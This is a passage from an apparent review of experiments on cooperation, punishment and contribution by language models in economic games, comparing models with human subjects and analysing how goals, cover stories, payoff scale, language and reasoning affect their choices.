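which is 0.5 in this game. The trouble is that cooperation now depends on everybody. If each of six other members is 90 percent likely to cooperate, the chance that all six will is only 53 percent.

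In groups, reciprocity theory relies on targeted punishment, where a member pays a small cost to reduce only a free rider's earnings. This creates another dilemma, because the punisher bears the whole cost but everyone gains if the free rider contributes more, so a self-interested member would rather leave the punishing to others.

The economists Ernst Fehr and Simon Gächter found that people punish free riders even at a cost to themselves. In *Cooperation and Punishment in Public Goods Experiments* (2000) and *Altruistic Punishment in Humans* (2002), subjects saw what each group member had contributed and could then pay to reduce individual members' earnings. Contributions rose, even among strangers. Punishing a stranger is consistent with intrinsic reciprocity when only other people will benefit from the stranger's later behaviour. But free riders who expect punishment have a selfish reason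 to contribute, so a few reciprocators can make strategic players cooperate.

### Choosing a group with or without sanctions

*Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025) tests whether language models also pay for sanctions. It adapts an experiment that Özgür Gürerk, Bernd Irlenbusch and Bettina Rockenbach ran with people in 2006. Seven copies of one model play 15 rounds. In each round, every copy chooses between a group with sanctions and a group without, and then contributes between 0 and 20 tokens. The experimenters multiply each group's contributions by 1.6 and divide the result equally among its members.

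In the group with sanctions, members then see who contributed what and can spend up to 20 further tokens on each other. Each token spent on a reward gives the recipient 1 token, and each token spent on a punishment takes away 3. The reported payoffs imply that players in the other group keep the extra 20 tokens, so these tokens are no reason to join either group. The copies see each other's moves from the last five rounds, but their identifying numbers change every round, so no copy can build a reputation or take revenge on a particular player. The prompts give the rules and the history but don't state a goal.

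Punishment is strong enough here to make free riding unprofitable. If all seven copies join the same group, each gets back 1.6/7, or about 0.23, of every token it contributes. A player that contributes nothing therefore keeps 15.4 more tokens than if it had contributed all 20, but it loses 18 if each of the six others punishes it once.

The table shows the results for people and models, ordered by contribution. Free riding means contributing 5 tokens or fewer.

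| Player | Mean contribution | Chose sanctions | Punishments per reward | Free riding | Mean payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 18.7 | 99.6% | 0.06 | 0% | 46.8 |
| People | 18.3 | 92.9% | 1.66 | – | – |
| GPT-4o mini | 14.9 | 58.9% | 0.50 | 0% | 41.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 14.3 | 98.5% | 0.05 | 0% | 45.7 |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 97.5% | 0.00 | 0% | 48.1 |
| o3-mini, high effort | 12.6 | 70.5% | 0.88 | 29.5% | 37.0 |
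| o3-mini, medium effort | 11.1 | 100% | 0.71 | 0% | 41.5 |
| o3-mini, low effort | 9.3 | 42.9% | 0.22 | 7.2% | 43.7 |
| o1-preview | 9.2 | 47.6% | 0.08 | 51.4% | 43.5 |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 28.0% | 0.60 | 69.3% | 39.8 |

The comparison with people is approximate because some of the human figures cover only the final rounds. Most models played five games, but o1-preview and o3-mini on high effort played one each.

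Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues sort the models into four types by how their contributions changed over time. The four models without extended reasoning became more cooperative and mostly settled at high contributions. In o1-mini's games, contributions declined towards zero. At low and medium reasoning effort, o3-mini contributed around 10 tokens whatever happened, while o1-preview and o3-mini at high effort switched between cooperation and defection. The reasoning models as a group contributed less than the others, but o3-mini's contributions rose with reasoning effort, which doesn't fit the idea that more reasoning by itself makes a model cooperate less.

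People punished more often than they rewarded, whereas every model did the reverse. A reward leaves the group's total unchanged because it moves a token from one player to another. A punishment destroys four tokens, one from the punisher and three from the target, so we can roughly estimate how much each model punished from its payoffs. Without punishment, players would average 40 tokens plus 0.6 for every token contributed. For GPT-4o, that is 48.2, almost exactly its actual payoff. For GPT-4o mini, it is 48.9, which is 7.5 more than it earned, so its copies must have handed out nearly two punishments per player per round. With o3-mini on high effort, punishment destroyed more tokens than cooperation created, and players ended up below the 40 tokens they would have had if nobody had contributed or punished.

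It is unclear whether the threat of sanctions caused any of the cooperation. GPT-4o mini chose the group without sanctions in about 41 percent of its decisions and still never free rode, while o3-mini on medium effort always chose the group with sanctions but contributed little more than half of its tokens. A group of seven cooperative Llama copies has no free rider to punish, so it can't show whether Llama would have punished one. Adding a scripted free rider would test this.

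### Changing the multiplier and the price of punishment

Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues then varied the rules for two models, Llama-3.3-70B and o1-mini, with one game per variant. Llama's contribution hardly moved:

| Variant | Llama-3.3-70B | o1-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Original rules | 18.7 | 5.4 |
| Multiplier 1.2 | 18.7 | 4.0 |
| Multiplier 2.5 | 18.8 | 1.4 |
| Punishment takes away 1 instead of 3 | 18.8 | 6.1 |
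| Punishment costs 3 instead of 1 | 18.5 | 3.3 |

A player that contributes for fear of punishment should contribute less when punishment is weaker. When each punishment takes away only 1 token, the other six players together need 16 punishments, instead of 6, to make free riding unprofitable. Llama contributed as much as before, which looks like a default, although a player that expects rewards for high contributors would also have no reason to change. The swings in o1-mini's figures are hard to interpret because its contributions already varied widely under the original rules, with a standard deviation of 8.2 tokens, and each variant was played only once.

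Llama's written reasons suggest that it may also have misjudged its return. In one example, it wrote that contributing everything would maximise the project's earnings and therefore its own. But it gets back less than a quarter of each token from the project, so this is wrong unless rewards from others cover the loss. The same passage mentions such rewards as a possibility. GPT-4o classified the reasons given for contributions. Among those from the increasingly cooperative models, 84.5 percent included payoff maximisation and 91.5 percent included an argument about cooperation. Some of these models may therefore have cooperated because they expected it to be profitable.

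Models responded more clearly to the multiplier when it varied over a wider range. Huynh, Dao-Sy and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory* with FAIRGAME, a program for running games between language models. Three players decided in each of ten rounds whether to contribute 10 units or nothing. The researchers set the multiplier to 1.1, 2.0 or 2.9 and told the players how many rounds there would be. The table shows the effect of one contribution.

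| Multiplier | Net cost to the contributor | Gain for each of the other two |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 6.3 | 3.7 |
| 2.0 | 3.3 | 6.7 |
| 2.9 | 0.3 | 9.7 |

A contribution costs the contributor something at all three multipliers, so backward induction predicts no contributions. In most rounds, Claude 3.5 Haiku, Mistral Large and GPT-4o all contributed more often when the multiplier was higher, which is evidence against a rigid default. A player that cares about the others would respond this way, but so would one that hopes to keep conditional cooperators contributing, because a higher multiplier reduces the loss from each contribution. Contribution rates began at roughly 40 to 60 percent and fell as the end approached. Human contributions also tend to start fairly high and decline in repeated public goods games.

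The prompt complicates both explanations because it instructed every player to maximise its personal payoff but also assigned each one a cooperative or a selfish personality. Under selfish instructions, the models contributed in at most about 2 percent of cases, so almost all of the response to the multiplier must come from games that included cooperative personalities. Huynh and colleagues also give the number of games per condition as ten in the design but as between six and ten in the results.

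The two studies covered different ranges of returns, which may explain why Llama didn't respond and these models did. With three players, the return per unit contributed runs from 0.37 to 0.97. With seven players, multipliers of 1.2 and 2.5 give returns of only 0.17 and 0.36. Neither study includes a case in which contributing helps nobody. That case matters most for detecting whether a model contributes by default, because even a generous player should stop contributing then.

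### A shared target and a risk of losing everything

*Cooperation Without Adaptation*, by several of the same researchers, includes such a case. Six players start with 40 units each. In each of ten rounds, every player puts 0, 2 or 4 units into a common pool, which is never paid back, and then sees what each of the others contributed. If the pool reaches 120 units, players keep whatever they did not contribute. If it falls short, everyone loses all their remaining money with probability p.

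Let x be a player's total contribution. The player's average payoff is

40 − x if the group reaches the target, and (1 − p)(40 − x) if it does not.

At p = 0, the two expressions are the same. Every unit a player contributes lowers its payoff by one unit, whatever the others do, and the other players gain nothing from it. Nothing is at risk, so attitudes to risk can't matter.

The same reasoning applies at any p below 1 once the outcome is settled. If the pool already holds 120, the savings are safe and a further unit is lost. If the target is out of reach, a further unit can't change the chance of a disaster. For example, if the pool holds 20 units after six rounds, the players can add at most 4 × 24 = 96, for a total of 116.

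Whether contributing is worthwhile can also depend on the risk, p, that players lose what they have kept if the group misses its target of 120 units. If all players contribute equally to reach the target, each gives 20 units and keeps 20 for certain. If nobody contributes, each keeps 40 with probability 1 − p. The expected payoffs are equal at p = 0.5, so the group does better on average by contributing exactly 120 when the risk is higher than that and nothing when it is lower. Nobody contributing is still an equilibrium at high risk, because one player's 40 units can't reach the target alone.

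The table shows how much a sixth player should contribute, depending on its goal, if the other five each contribute 20 in total.

| What determines the contribution | p = 0 | p = 0.1 | p = 0.9 | Once the outcome is settled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own average payoff | 0 | 0 | 20 | Nothing more |
| The group's total average payoff | 0 | 0 | 20 | Nothing more |
| A default of paying an equal share | 20 | 20 | 20 | Keeps paying |

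Even a player who cares only about the group should pay nothing at p = 0.1. If it pays 20, the six players keep 120 units in total. If it pays nothing, they hold 140 and have a 0.9 probability of keeping them, which is 126 on average. Self-interest and concern for the group therefore lead to the same choice in each column, while a default of paying leads to a different choice except at high risk.

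### Contributions at zero risk

*Cooperation Without Adaptation* tested one model from each of five companies: GPT-5.6 Luna, Claude Haiku 4.5, Grok 4.20, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite and Qwen3-235B. For each model, six copies played together ten times at each of eleven risk levels from 0 to 1. The standard prompt never stated the player's goal, but it said the group "must" reach the target. The researchers later replaced wording like this with neutral phrases and, in a further version, added an opening paragraph saying that "the only thing that matters to you is your own final cash payoff".

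The table gives the mean contribution per player, out of 40, under the standard prompt and with the goal stated.

| Model | Standard, p = 0 | Standard, p = 0.1 | Standard, p = 0.9 | Goal, p = 0 | Goal, p = 0.1 | Goal, p = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20.9 | 20.6 | 21.2 | 0.3 | 19.8 | 20.2 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 20.0 | 20.0 | 20.0 | 1.4 | 20.2 | 20.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.0 | 20.0 | 19.8 | 0.2 | 7.7 | 20.1 |
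| Qwen3-235B | 18.0 | 18.4 | 18.4 | 4.8 | 6.4 | 10.1 |
| Grok 4.20 | 37.4 | 31.9 | 38.2 | 36.7 | 36.7 | 38.7 |

Under the standard prompt, all the models except Luna contributed at zero risk, where the money protected nothing. Luna contributed nothing at zero risk and about 20 at every positive risk, so it responded to whether there was a risk but not to its size. Haiku, Gemini and Qwen gave nearly the same amount at every risk level. Human groups in the original experiment, by Manfred Milinski and colleagues (2008), did respond to the size of the risk. Half of the groups collected enough at p = 0.9, and none did at p = 0.1.

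A steady contribution at positive risk isn't conclusive by itself, because a very cautious player would also contribute at p = 0.1. For example, if a player values money by its logarithm, ending up with nothing is infinitely bad, so they would prefer a certain 20 to any gamble that could leave them with nothing. Caution can't explain contributing at p = 0, where there is no risk to avoid.

The prompt included two hints at an equal split, one of which was that the target meant an average of 2 per player per round. When the researchers deleted both hints, Haiku, Gemini and Luna still contributed about 20, while Qwen's contribution rose to about 35 and Grok's to 40. The hints had therefore reduced Qwen's and Grok's contributions, but they were not the reason the models contributed at all.

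Neutral wording also made little difference at zero risk, with Haiku still giving 18.0, Gemini 19.9 and Qwen 18.1. The neutral prompt kept the statement that the outcome depended on reaching 120, which is untrue at p = 0 and may have encouraged contributions. But the version with a stated goal kept that statement too, and most zero-risk contributions disappeared, with only Grok contributing about as much as before.

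The goal had less effect on how the models treated different positive risks. Haiku and Gemini went back to contributing about 20 as soon as p reached 0.1. Only Luna contributed little at low risk and the equal share at high risk, which is roughly what theory predicts for a self-interested player. Its contributions at p = 0.1 were still wasteful, because 53 of the 60 players contributed something but no group reached the target.

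The added paragraph may have worked by making the models selfish, or by giving them an objective, which the standard prompt lacked. The researchers point out that a version telling the models to maximise the group's payoff would help to separate these explanations. At p = 0, that objective also requires contributing nothing. If this version cut contributions as much as the selfish one did, the likely explanation would be that the models had lacked a clear objective.

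### Correct answers and unchanged play

The models may have contributed steadily because they couldn't work out what the risk implied. To check this, the researchers repeated the standard game at p = 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9 and questioned one player in separate calls that didn't affect play. All five models answered every question about the rules correctly, but the answers to those questions were just numbers printed in the prompt.

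A harder question was whether a player gets more cash on average by contributing 2 every round in a group that reaches the target or by contributing nothing in a group that misses it. Haiku was right every time, Gemini 99 percent of the time and Luna 84 percent. Early in the games at p = 0.1, these three models answered 97 percent of the time that contributing nothing pays more. The same players went on to contribute 20.1 units on average, compared with 20.3 at p = 0.9. Qwen always answered that contributing nothing pays more, even at p = 0.9, and Grok tended to give the same answer, but both still contributed.

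So a wrong estimate of the average payoffs doesn't explain why Haiku, Gemini and Luna contributed at low risk. It's still unclear whether they acted against their own aims, because the question was about average cash, and the standard prompt didn't instruct them to maximise it. A very cautious player could also answer correctly and still contribute. The researchers asked the question only at positive risks and under the standard prompt. Asking it at p = 0, with the goal stated, would leave much less room for these explanations.

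### Partners that follow fixed rules

The researchers also placed a single model among five scripted partners, which always contributed 0, always contributed 2, always contributed 4 or copied the group. The model does best by contributing nothing when its partners never contribute, because the group can't reach the target, and when they always contribute 4, because the group reaches it without the model's help. In all 500 of these games the model contributed something, but a player that doesn't know its partners are scripted may reasonably contribute for a few rounds before it works out how they behave.

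The models' contributions after the outcome was settled are therefore better evidence. Luna stopped contributing entirely at that point, and Haiku and Gemini almost entirely. Qwen wasted 12.1 units per game with partners who gave nothing and 8.1 with generous partners, while Grok wasted 11.1 and 16.2, respectively. The prompt listed every past contribution but not the running total, so some of this waste could come from addition errors.

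Total contributions also varied with the partners:

| Model | Partners give 0 | Partners give 2 | Partners give 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 7.8 | 21.1 | 15.3 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 13.9 | 20.0 | 10.9 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 8.5 | 20.0 | 4.5 |
| Qwen3-235B | 29.9 | 18.1 | 20.4 |
| Grok 4.20 | 30.7 | 29.9 | 32.9 |

Haiku, Gemini and Luna contributed most when their partners contributed an equal share and less when their partners contributed double, whereas a reciprocator would contribute most with the most generous partners. This suggests that the three models were working towards the target and stopped when it was secure or out of reach. It would also explain why Haiku and Gemini contributed at zero risk, where reaching 120 had no value but the prompt still presented it as the group's task. If so, the models' default is to adjust their contributions to progress towards the target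 rather than to contribute 2 every round, with little regard for whether the target is worth reaching.

### Copies of one model and mixed groups

When six copies of Gemini played together, they reached the target in every game. At high risk, this result fits every row of the table of predictions above, because a player who expects five equal contributions should pay an equal share out of self-interest, out of concern for the group or by default. Playing with copies also gives each player partners whose behavior suits its own habit. Success rates also don't show whether groups contributed more than they needed to. Grok's groups reached the target in every game too, but their players kept an average of 5 units each, compared with 20 for Gemini's.

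Gemini's success was fragile in mixed groups. Five Gemini players and one Qwen player reached the target in only 11 of 30 games, mostly because Qwen tended to skip its last payment and the Gemini players, who paid exactly equal shares, left no surplus to cover it. Five Haiku players and one Qwen player succeeded in all 30 games, since Haiku usually paid a little more than its share. One Grok player was enough for a group with five Qwen players to reach the target in 25 of 30 games.

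Such generosity costs a player money because all six players share the same pool and lottery. Whoever contributes less than another player in the same game earns more on average, unless the group misses the target at p = 1. *Cooperation Without Adaptation* simulated what happens when players imitate those who earn more. In a population of six, where everyone plays in the same group, imitation favoured Qwen. At p = 0.9, such populations reached the target in 47 percent of games, compared with 76 percent when the researchers picked a model at random. In a population of 30 with randomly mixed groups, imitation favoured Gemini at moderate and high risk, because players also competed with members of other groups, and groups that reached the target did better. Players in this game cannot sanction an individual low contributor, whereas players in Fehr and Gächter's experiments could.

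## How instructions, framing and reasoning change the choice

In Tewolde and colleagues' *CoopEval*, GPT-4o cooperated about half of the time in most one-shot games. In Li and Shirado's *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (2025), the same model cooperated in 95 of 100 trials of a one-shot prisoner's dilemma. The payoffs were 300, 200, 100 and 0, exactly 100 times those in *CoopEval*, so the incentives were the same. But *CoopEval* told the models to maximise their own points, whereas Li and Shirado stated no goal. The wording and the size of the numbers also differed, and the models in *CoopEval* wrote out reasons for their choices. Any of these differences could have changed what GPT-4o did.

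### The goal in the prompt

*The Machine Psychology of Cooperation* kept the rules of two games fixed and changed the character GPT-3.5 was told to play. Phelps and Russell wrote three opening sentences for each of four roles (altruistic, cooperative, competitive and selfish), describing characters such as a "selfless philanthropist" or a "ruthless equities trader". Control prompts described a participant in a psychology experiment or a helpful assistant, or gave no description. They also randomly varied the option labels, the order of the options, the use of capitals and other details, so that no single wording would decide the result. They ran the resulting 450 simulated players on three versions of GPT-3.5.

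Each player took part in a one-shot dictator game and in six-round prisoner's dilemmas. Partners in the prisoner's dilemmas followed one of four scripts: always cooperate, always defect, tit-for-tat, or tit-for-tat with an opening defection.

| Role | Share given as dictator | Cooperation in the repeated dilemma |
|---|---|---|
| Altruistic | 44% | 67% |
| Cooperative | 38% | 62% |
| Control | 18% | 56% |
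| Selfish | 5% | 41% |
| Competitive | 3% | 34% |

The instructions for the dictator game told every player that the goal was to earn money for itself. This may be why the control group gave only 18 percent, whereas GPT-3.5 had tended to give half in Brookins and DeBacker's experiment. The altruistic players gave 44 percent despite the same instruction, so their assigned character mattered more than the stated goal.

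Phelps and Russell conclude that repetition raises cooperation, based on higher figures for the repeated prisoner's dilemma than for the dictator game. But the dilemma figures are shares of cooperative moves, while the dictator game figures are shares of money given away, and the two games have different incentives. A proper comparison would use repeated and one-shot versions of the dilemma with the same roles.

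A selfish player can earn more by cooperating in the repeated dilemma. The payoffs were 7, 5, 3 and 0 dollars, so over six rounds with a tit-for-tat partner, steady cooperation earns 6 × 5 = 30 dollars and steady defection earns 7 + 5 × 3 = 22. Yet in the selfish role, the newest version of GPT-3.5 treated tit-for-tat partners and constant defectors almost the same. It seems to have acted out a selfish character without working out what would earn the most. When one sentence in the prompt gave it an altruistic role instead, the same version cooperated almost unconditionally, at least 75 percent of the time with every partner, including the one that always defected.

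A cover story can also contain a goal. *Strategic behavior of large language models and the role of game structure* (Lorè and Heydari, 2024) presented the same payoffs as a business meeting, a chat between friends and three other situations. *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* (Han, Huynh and colleagues, 2026) told each player to minimise its penalties but also described the player as either cooperative or selfish. The table compares these prompts with those of other studies.

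| Study | Goal or role in the prompt | One result |
|---|---|---|
| Tewolde and colleagues | Maximise own total points | Recent models nearly always defected in one-shot dilemmas and often cooperated in repeated ones |
| Payne and Alloui-Cros | Maximise own total score | At δ = 0.25, Gemini 2.5 Flash cooperated in 2% of moves and GPT-4o mini in 96% |
| Fontana and colleagues | Earn as many points as possible in the long run | Llama 2 overlooked occasional defections; Llama 3 did not |
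| Liu and colleagues | Aim for long-term earnings | Almost full cooperation in the dilemma with one past round visible |
| Huynh and colleagues | Maximise own payoff, plus a cooperative or selfish personality | Almost no contributions with the selfish personality |
| Han and colleagues | Minimise own penalties, plus a cooperative or selfish personality | Cooperation from 27% to 91%, depending on the model and the payoff size |
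| Phelps and Russell | Earn money for oneself (dictator game), plus one of five roles | Gifts from 3% to 44% |
| Lorè and Heydari | Highest score, presented as profit, friendship or another benefit | GPT-4 always cooperated with a friend and mostly defected in other dilemmas |
| Zheng and colleagues | Role of a student paid for points | One-shot cooperation from 0% to 100%, depending on the model |
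| Gao and Raffo | Act as a human with limited ability to find the best strategy | Most models cooperated far more than people when partners changed |
| Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues | None | Mean contributions from 5.4 to 18.7 out of 20 |
| Li and Shirado | None | One-shot cooperation from 0% to 100%, depending on the model |
| *Cooperation Without Adaptation* | The group "must" reach its target; in another version, only one's own cash matters | The second version removed most contributions at zero risk |

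These differences explain part of the disagreement between studies. The prompts behind the most generous one-shot results often gave no goal or asked the model to act like a human, while *CoopEval*, in which models almost always defected, asked them to earn points. But the model also matters, since GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash behaved in opposite ways when Payne and Alloui-Cros gave them the same instruction. *Cooperation Without Adaptation* gives better evidence about the effect of goals than comparing rows does, because it changed the goal within one experiment and kept the models and the game the same.

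### Cover stories and option labels

In 2023, Lorè and Heydari tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 in four one-shot games. The table lists the payoffs, using the same letters as before.

| Game | R | T | S | P | Best move for a self-interested player |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 5 | 10 | 2 | 3 | Defect |
| Snowdrift | 5 | 10 | 3 | 2 | The opposite of the partner's move |
| Stag hunt | 10 | 5 | 2 | 3 | The same as the partner's move |
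| Prisoner's delight | 10 | 5 | 3 | 2 | Cooperate |

Each game was paired with five stories: a summit between delegates from two countries, a meeting of two chief executives, talks between industry leaders about environmental policy, a conversation between colleagues who want a promotion, and a chat between friends. Each model answered each combination of game and story 300 times.

The story used to frame the game affected GPT-3.5's choices more than the payoffs did. The model often defected even in the prisoner's delight, where cooperation earns more whatever the partner does. When the researchers asked it to explain one such choice, its explanation included the false statement that 2 points were more than 3. Some of its defections may therefore have come from errors in comparing payoffs.

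GPT-4 responded more to the payoffs, but only coarsely. Outside the friends' story, it mostly defected when defecting against a cooperator earned 10 points, and cooperated when mutual cooperation earned 10. Always choosing the move that could earn 10 points would produce nearly the same choices. In the snowdrift game, a player that expects its partner to defect should cooperate, which earns 3 points instead of 2, but GPT-4 played it much like the prisoner's dilemma. Llama 2 distinguished the four games better than GPT-4, although the stories influenced it more.

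In the friends' story, GPT-4 cooperated in every game. The numbers were the same as in the chief executives' story, but the prompts, printed in full in *Strategic Behavior of Large Language Models* (Lorè and Heydari, 2023), changed what they stood for. The prompts told the chief executive to seek the largest profit for the firm and the friend to choose what would most benefit the friendship. GPT-4 may have cooperated because it was following that goal. A cleaner test would tell the friends to maximise their own money, so that only the relationship differed between the two stories.

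Option labels can matter too. Lorè and Heydari called the moves C and D, game theory's usual abbreviations for "cooperate" and "defect", which may have helped a model recognise the game. Li and Shirado used "Option A" and "Option B", but always made A the cooperative move, and in two other games they made A the option to punish. Gemini 2.0 Flash chose A in 96 percent of trials in the dilemma and in 100 percent in the other three games with these labels. A preference for the first option or its label could explain these results, as it could in Gao and Raffo's experiment.

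### Payoff size and language

In standard theory, multiplying every payoff in a game by the same positive number leaves the best replies and the equilibria unchanged. The thresholds for δ also stay the same, because each is a ratio of payoff differences. Han and colleagues used this scaling as a test with a known correct answer, since a player who cares only about the payoffs should not change its behaviour.

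In one study, five models played copies of themselves in a ten-round prisoner's dilemma with an announced end. The prompt described a criminal interrogation and gave the payoffs as penalties: 0 for defecting against a cooperator, 2 each for mutual cooperation, 6 each for mutual defection and 10 for cooperating with a defector. The researchers multiplied these penalties by ten factors, from 0.01 to 1,000, and wrote the prompts in English, French, Vietnamese, Chinese and Arabic. The models played 10,000 games in total.

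The table gives the lowest and highest cooperation rates across the ten factors, and the effect of personality, which is the cooperation rate of players described as cooperative minus that of players described as selfish. "Small penalties" are those at the two lowest factors, where no number in the prompt exceeds 1.

| Model | Lowest rate | Highest rate | Personality effect, small penalties | Personality effect, larger penalties |
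|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 37% | 45% | −22 points | +21 points |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 44% | 68% | −14 | +2 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68% | 87% | −46 | +22 |
| Qwen3-235B | 40% | 49% | −91 | −68 |
| Grok 4.20 | 27% | 91% | −44 | −30 |

Some gap between the highest and lowest of ten rates would appear by chance, so Han and colleagues shuffled the factors among the games 2,000 times and recalculated the gap each time. For all five models, the real gap was larger than nearly all of the shuffled ones. Grok mostly defected when the penalties were tiny and mostly cooperated when they were of ordinary size. GPT-5.4 Nano's cooperation also rose, while Qwen's fell slightly. The largest changes came at factors of 1 or below, and moving from ordinary numbers to very large ones had no consistent effect. The hundredfold difference in payoffs between *CoopEval* and Li and Shirado's study is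 therefore less likely than the goal to explain GPT-4o's different behaviour.

The personality effects are harder to understand. With small penalties, all five models cooperated more when the prompt called them selfish, and Qwen and Grok did so at every payoff size. Han and colleagues suggest several possible causes, including how models process decimal fractions, how the companies trained them, and the parts of the prompt that stay the same when the payoffs change. One of those parts could be the interrogation story, since a "cooperative" suspect might be one who cooperates with the police, which in this game would mean betraying the partner. This could help explain the results for Qwen and Grok, but not why Claude and Gemini reversed direction as the penalties grew. Repeating the game with a neutral story would test whether the interrogation story contributes to the effect.

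The results also varied by language. For each model, the gap between the highest and lowest rates was about twice as large in some languages as in others, and English produced the largest gap for four of the five models. The most cooperative language differed from model to model. But these comparisons don't isolate the effect of language, because the Arabic and Chinese prompts listed penalties but told the players to maximise a reward.

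### Reasoning before the answer

Li and Shirado first tested reasoning in a one-shot public goods game with four players. Each player has 100 points and either contributes all of them or keeps them. The experimenters double the contributions and divide them equally among the four, so a contributor gets back 50 of its 100 points and each other player gains 50. GPT-4o contributed in 96 percent of trials. When it had to write five or six steps of reasoning first, contributions dropped by about 60 percent. With 15 steps, it contributed in 33 percent of trials.

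In one trial, GPT-4o's first step was to clarify the objective and its last was to "consider uncertainty and ensure self-interest". The prompt had given no objective, so the model supplied a selfish one. Writing out steps may have lowered cooperation by making the model look for something to maximise.

In a second test, GPT-4o answered and was then asked to reflect on its answer, consider the outcomes and answer again. Cooperation fell by 57.7 percent. This is weaker evidence about reasoning, because a request to reconsider can suggest that the first answer was wrong. Nearly all of the first answers were to contribute, so changing an answer usually meant cooperating less. Giving the same request to a model that starts by defecting would show whether reflection reduces cooperation or just makes models change their answers.

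The main experiment compared four pairs of models, one with extended reasoning and one without, in six games. The dictator game, the prisoner's dilemma and the public goods game measured cooperation. The other three measured how willing a model was to punish:

- In the ultimatum game, the model named the lowest offer it would accept out of 100 points.
- In second-party punishment, the model had given its partner 50 points and received none in return. It could pay 6 points to take 30 away from the partner.
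- In third-party punishment, the model saw one player take points from another and could punish the taker at the same price.

The table gives each model's result without reasoning and then with it, based on 100 trials per game. The figures for the dictator and ultimatum games are average points out of 100, and the others are percentages of trials.

| Game | GPT-4o → o1 | Gemini 2.0 Flash → Flash Thinking | DeepSeek-V3 → R1 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet → with extended thinking |
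|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dictator: amount given | 49.6 → 42.0 | 47.3 → 29.7 | 48.8 → 27.6 | 41.0 → 32.1 |
| Prisoner's dilemma: cooperated | 95 → 16 | 96 → 3 | 3 → 0 | 100 → 96 |
| Public goods: contributed | 96 → 20 | 100 → 2 | 23 → 0 | 99 → 93 |
| Ultimatum: lowest acceptable offer | 10.0 → 6.8 | 9.2 → 7.6 | 10.0 → 21.9 | Higher with reasoning |
| Second-party: punished | 13 → 4 | 100 → 74 | 90 → 79 | Lower with reasoning |
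| Third-party: punished | 98 → 59 | 100 → 81 | 95 → 100 | Higher with reasoning |

Cooperation was lower with reasoning in every pair, but the size of the difference varied widely. In the two dilemmas, OpenAI's and Google's models almost always cooperated without reasoning but rarely did with it. DeepSeek-V3 defected in most trials even without reasoning. Claude still cooperated in more than 90 percent of trials when it reasoned.

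The Claude pair is the best test of reasoning's effect because it compares one model with reasoning switched on and off. The other pairs compare separate models, which may differ in training in ways unrelated to reasoning. Claude's cooperation in the dilemmas also changed the least among the models that cooperated often without reasoning. But GPT-4o contributed less when it had to write out steps, so the large difference between GPT-4o and o1 probably isn't all due to unrelated differences in training.

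All 100 trials of each game used the same prompt, so it is unclear whether the results would hold with different wording. The prompts also described future interaction as "uncertain", so the games were not strictly one-shot from the model's point of view, and some of the cooperation and punishment could have been strategic.

Li and Shirado took their title from a 2012 study by David Rand and colleagues, in which people who decided faster contributed more to a public good. Rand's team concluded that people cooperate by intuition and become selfish when they reflect, although other researchers dispute this. Li and Shirado suggest, but don't test, that training on human feedback makes models generous, while reasoning techniques make them competitive, a carryover from programs built to win games such as poker.

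### Groups that mix the two kinds of model

Li and Shirado then had groups of four play ten rounds of the public goods game, with 100 runs for each mix of GPT-4o and o1. They did not tell the models in advance that the game would repeat. After each round, they told each model how many others had contributed and that it would play again with the same group.

Groups of four GPT-4o players earned 3,932 points on average, and groups of four o1 players earned 740. These figures match the group's total gain over keeping everything. Each contribution of 100 points becomes 200, so the group gains 100, and with 40 possible contributions the maximum gain is 4,000. The averages therefore correspond to contribution rates of about 98 and 19 percent.

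In groups of two GPT-4o and two o1 players, GPT-4o at first contributed 95 percent of the time and o1 20 percent. GPT-4o then contributed less and o1 more, until the group's overall contribution rate settled below 50 percent. In mixed groups, o1 earned more than GPT-4o because it kept its points more often while sharing in GPT-4o's contributions. But groups with more o1 players earned less in total.

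The rise in o1's contributions means that it wasn't simply defecting by default. It could have been repaying the others for contributing or trying to keep them contributing. A threat to stop contributing can sustain cooperation here if δ is at least (1 − 0.5)/(3 × 0.5), or one third, by the formula for groups given earlier. A self-interested player that expected several more rounds could therefore have had reason to contribute. The all-o1 groups never reached cooperation, although it may have been an equilibrium for them too.

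### Three explanations for the effect of reasoning

Reasoning may make a model put its own payoff first regardless of the prompt. Or it may help the model work out which move best serves its goal, in which case reasoning should reduce cooperation where cooperating lowers the model's payoff and increase it where cooperating raises that payoff. Or the model may recognise a textbook problem and give the textbook answer, which in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma is to defect.

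DeepSeek-R1's results suggest that selfishness isn't the full explanation. It never cooperated in either dilemma, but it gave away 27.6 points as dictator and spent points to punish in all 100 third-party punishment trials, where it had nothing obvious to gain. Its gift is close to the human average of 28 percent in Engel's meta-study, so R1 may have been reproducing a known experimental result, but a single match could easily be a coincidence.

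Other experiments fit the idea that reasoning helps a model follow incentives. Tak and colleagues gave a small Qwen model with reasoning a choice between a sure sum and a gamble, and it switched to the gamble almost exactly where the gamble's expected gain became larger. It was less consistent when the odds were unknown, and tended to avoid such gambles even when they were worth as much. Liu and colleagues found that written reasoning reduced cooperation in dilemmas where players could see no past rounds, but players nearly always cooperated once they could see one. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues found that o3-mini contributed more at higher reasoning effort in a game where sanctions can make contributing worthwhile. Extended reasoning isn't always necessary, though. In *CoopEval*, Gemini 3 Flash defected in one-shot games and cooperated in repeated ones even without it.

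Most of this would also fit textbook answers, since textbooks recommend defection in a single dilemma and often praise tit-for-tat in a repeated one. When Lorè and Heydari asked GPT-4 for explanations, it tended to mistake other games for the prisoner's dilemma. In one case, though, it called a stag hunt a classic prisoner's dilemma but cooperated because both players would earn 10, even though the textbook move in that dilemma is to defect.

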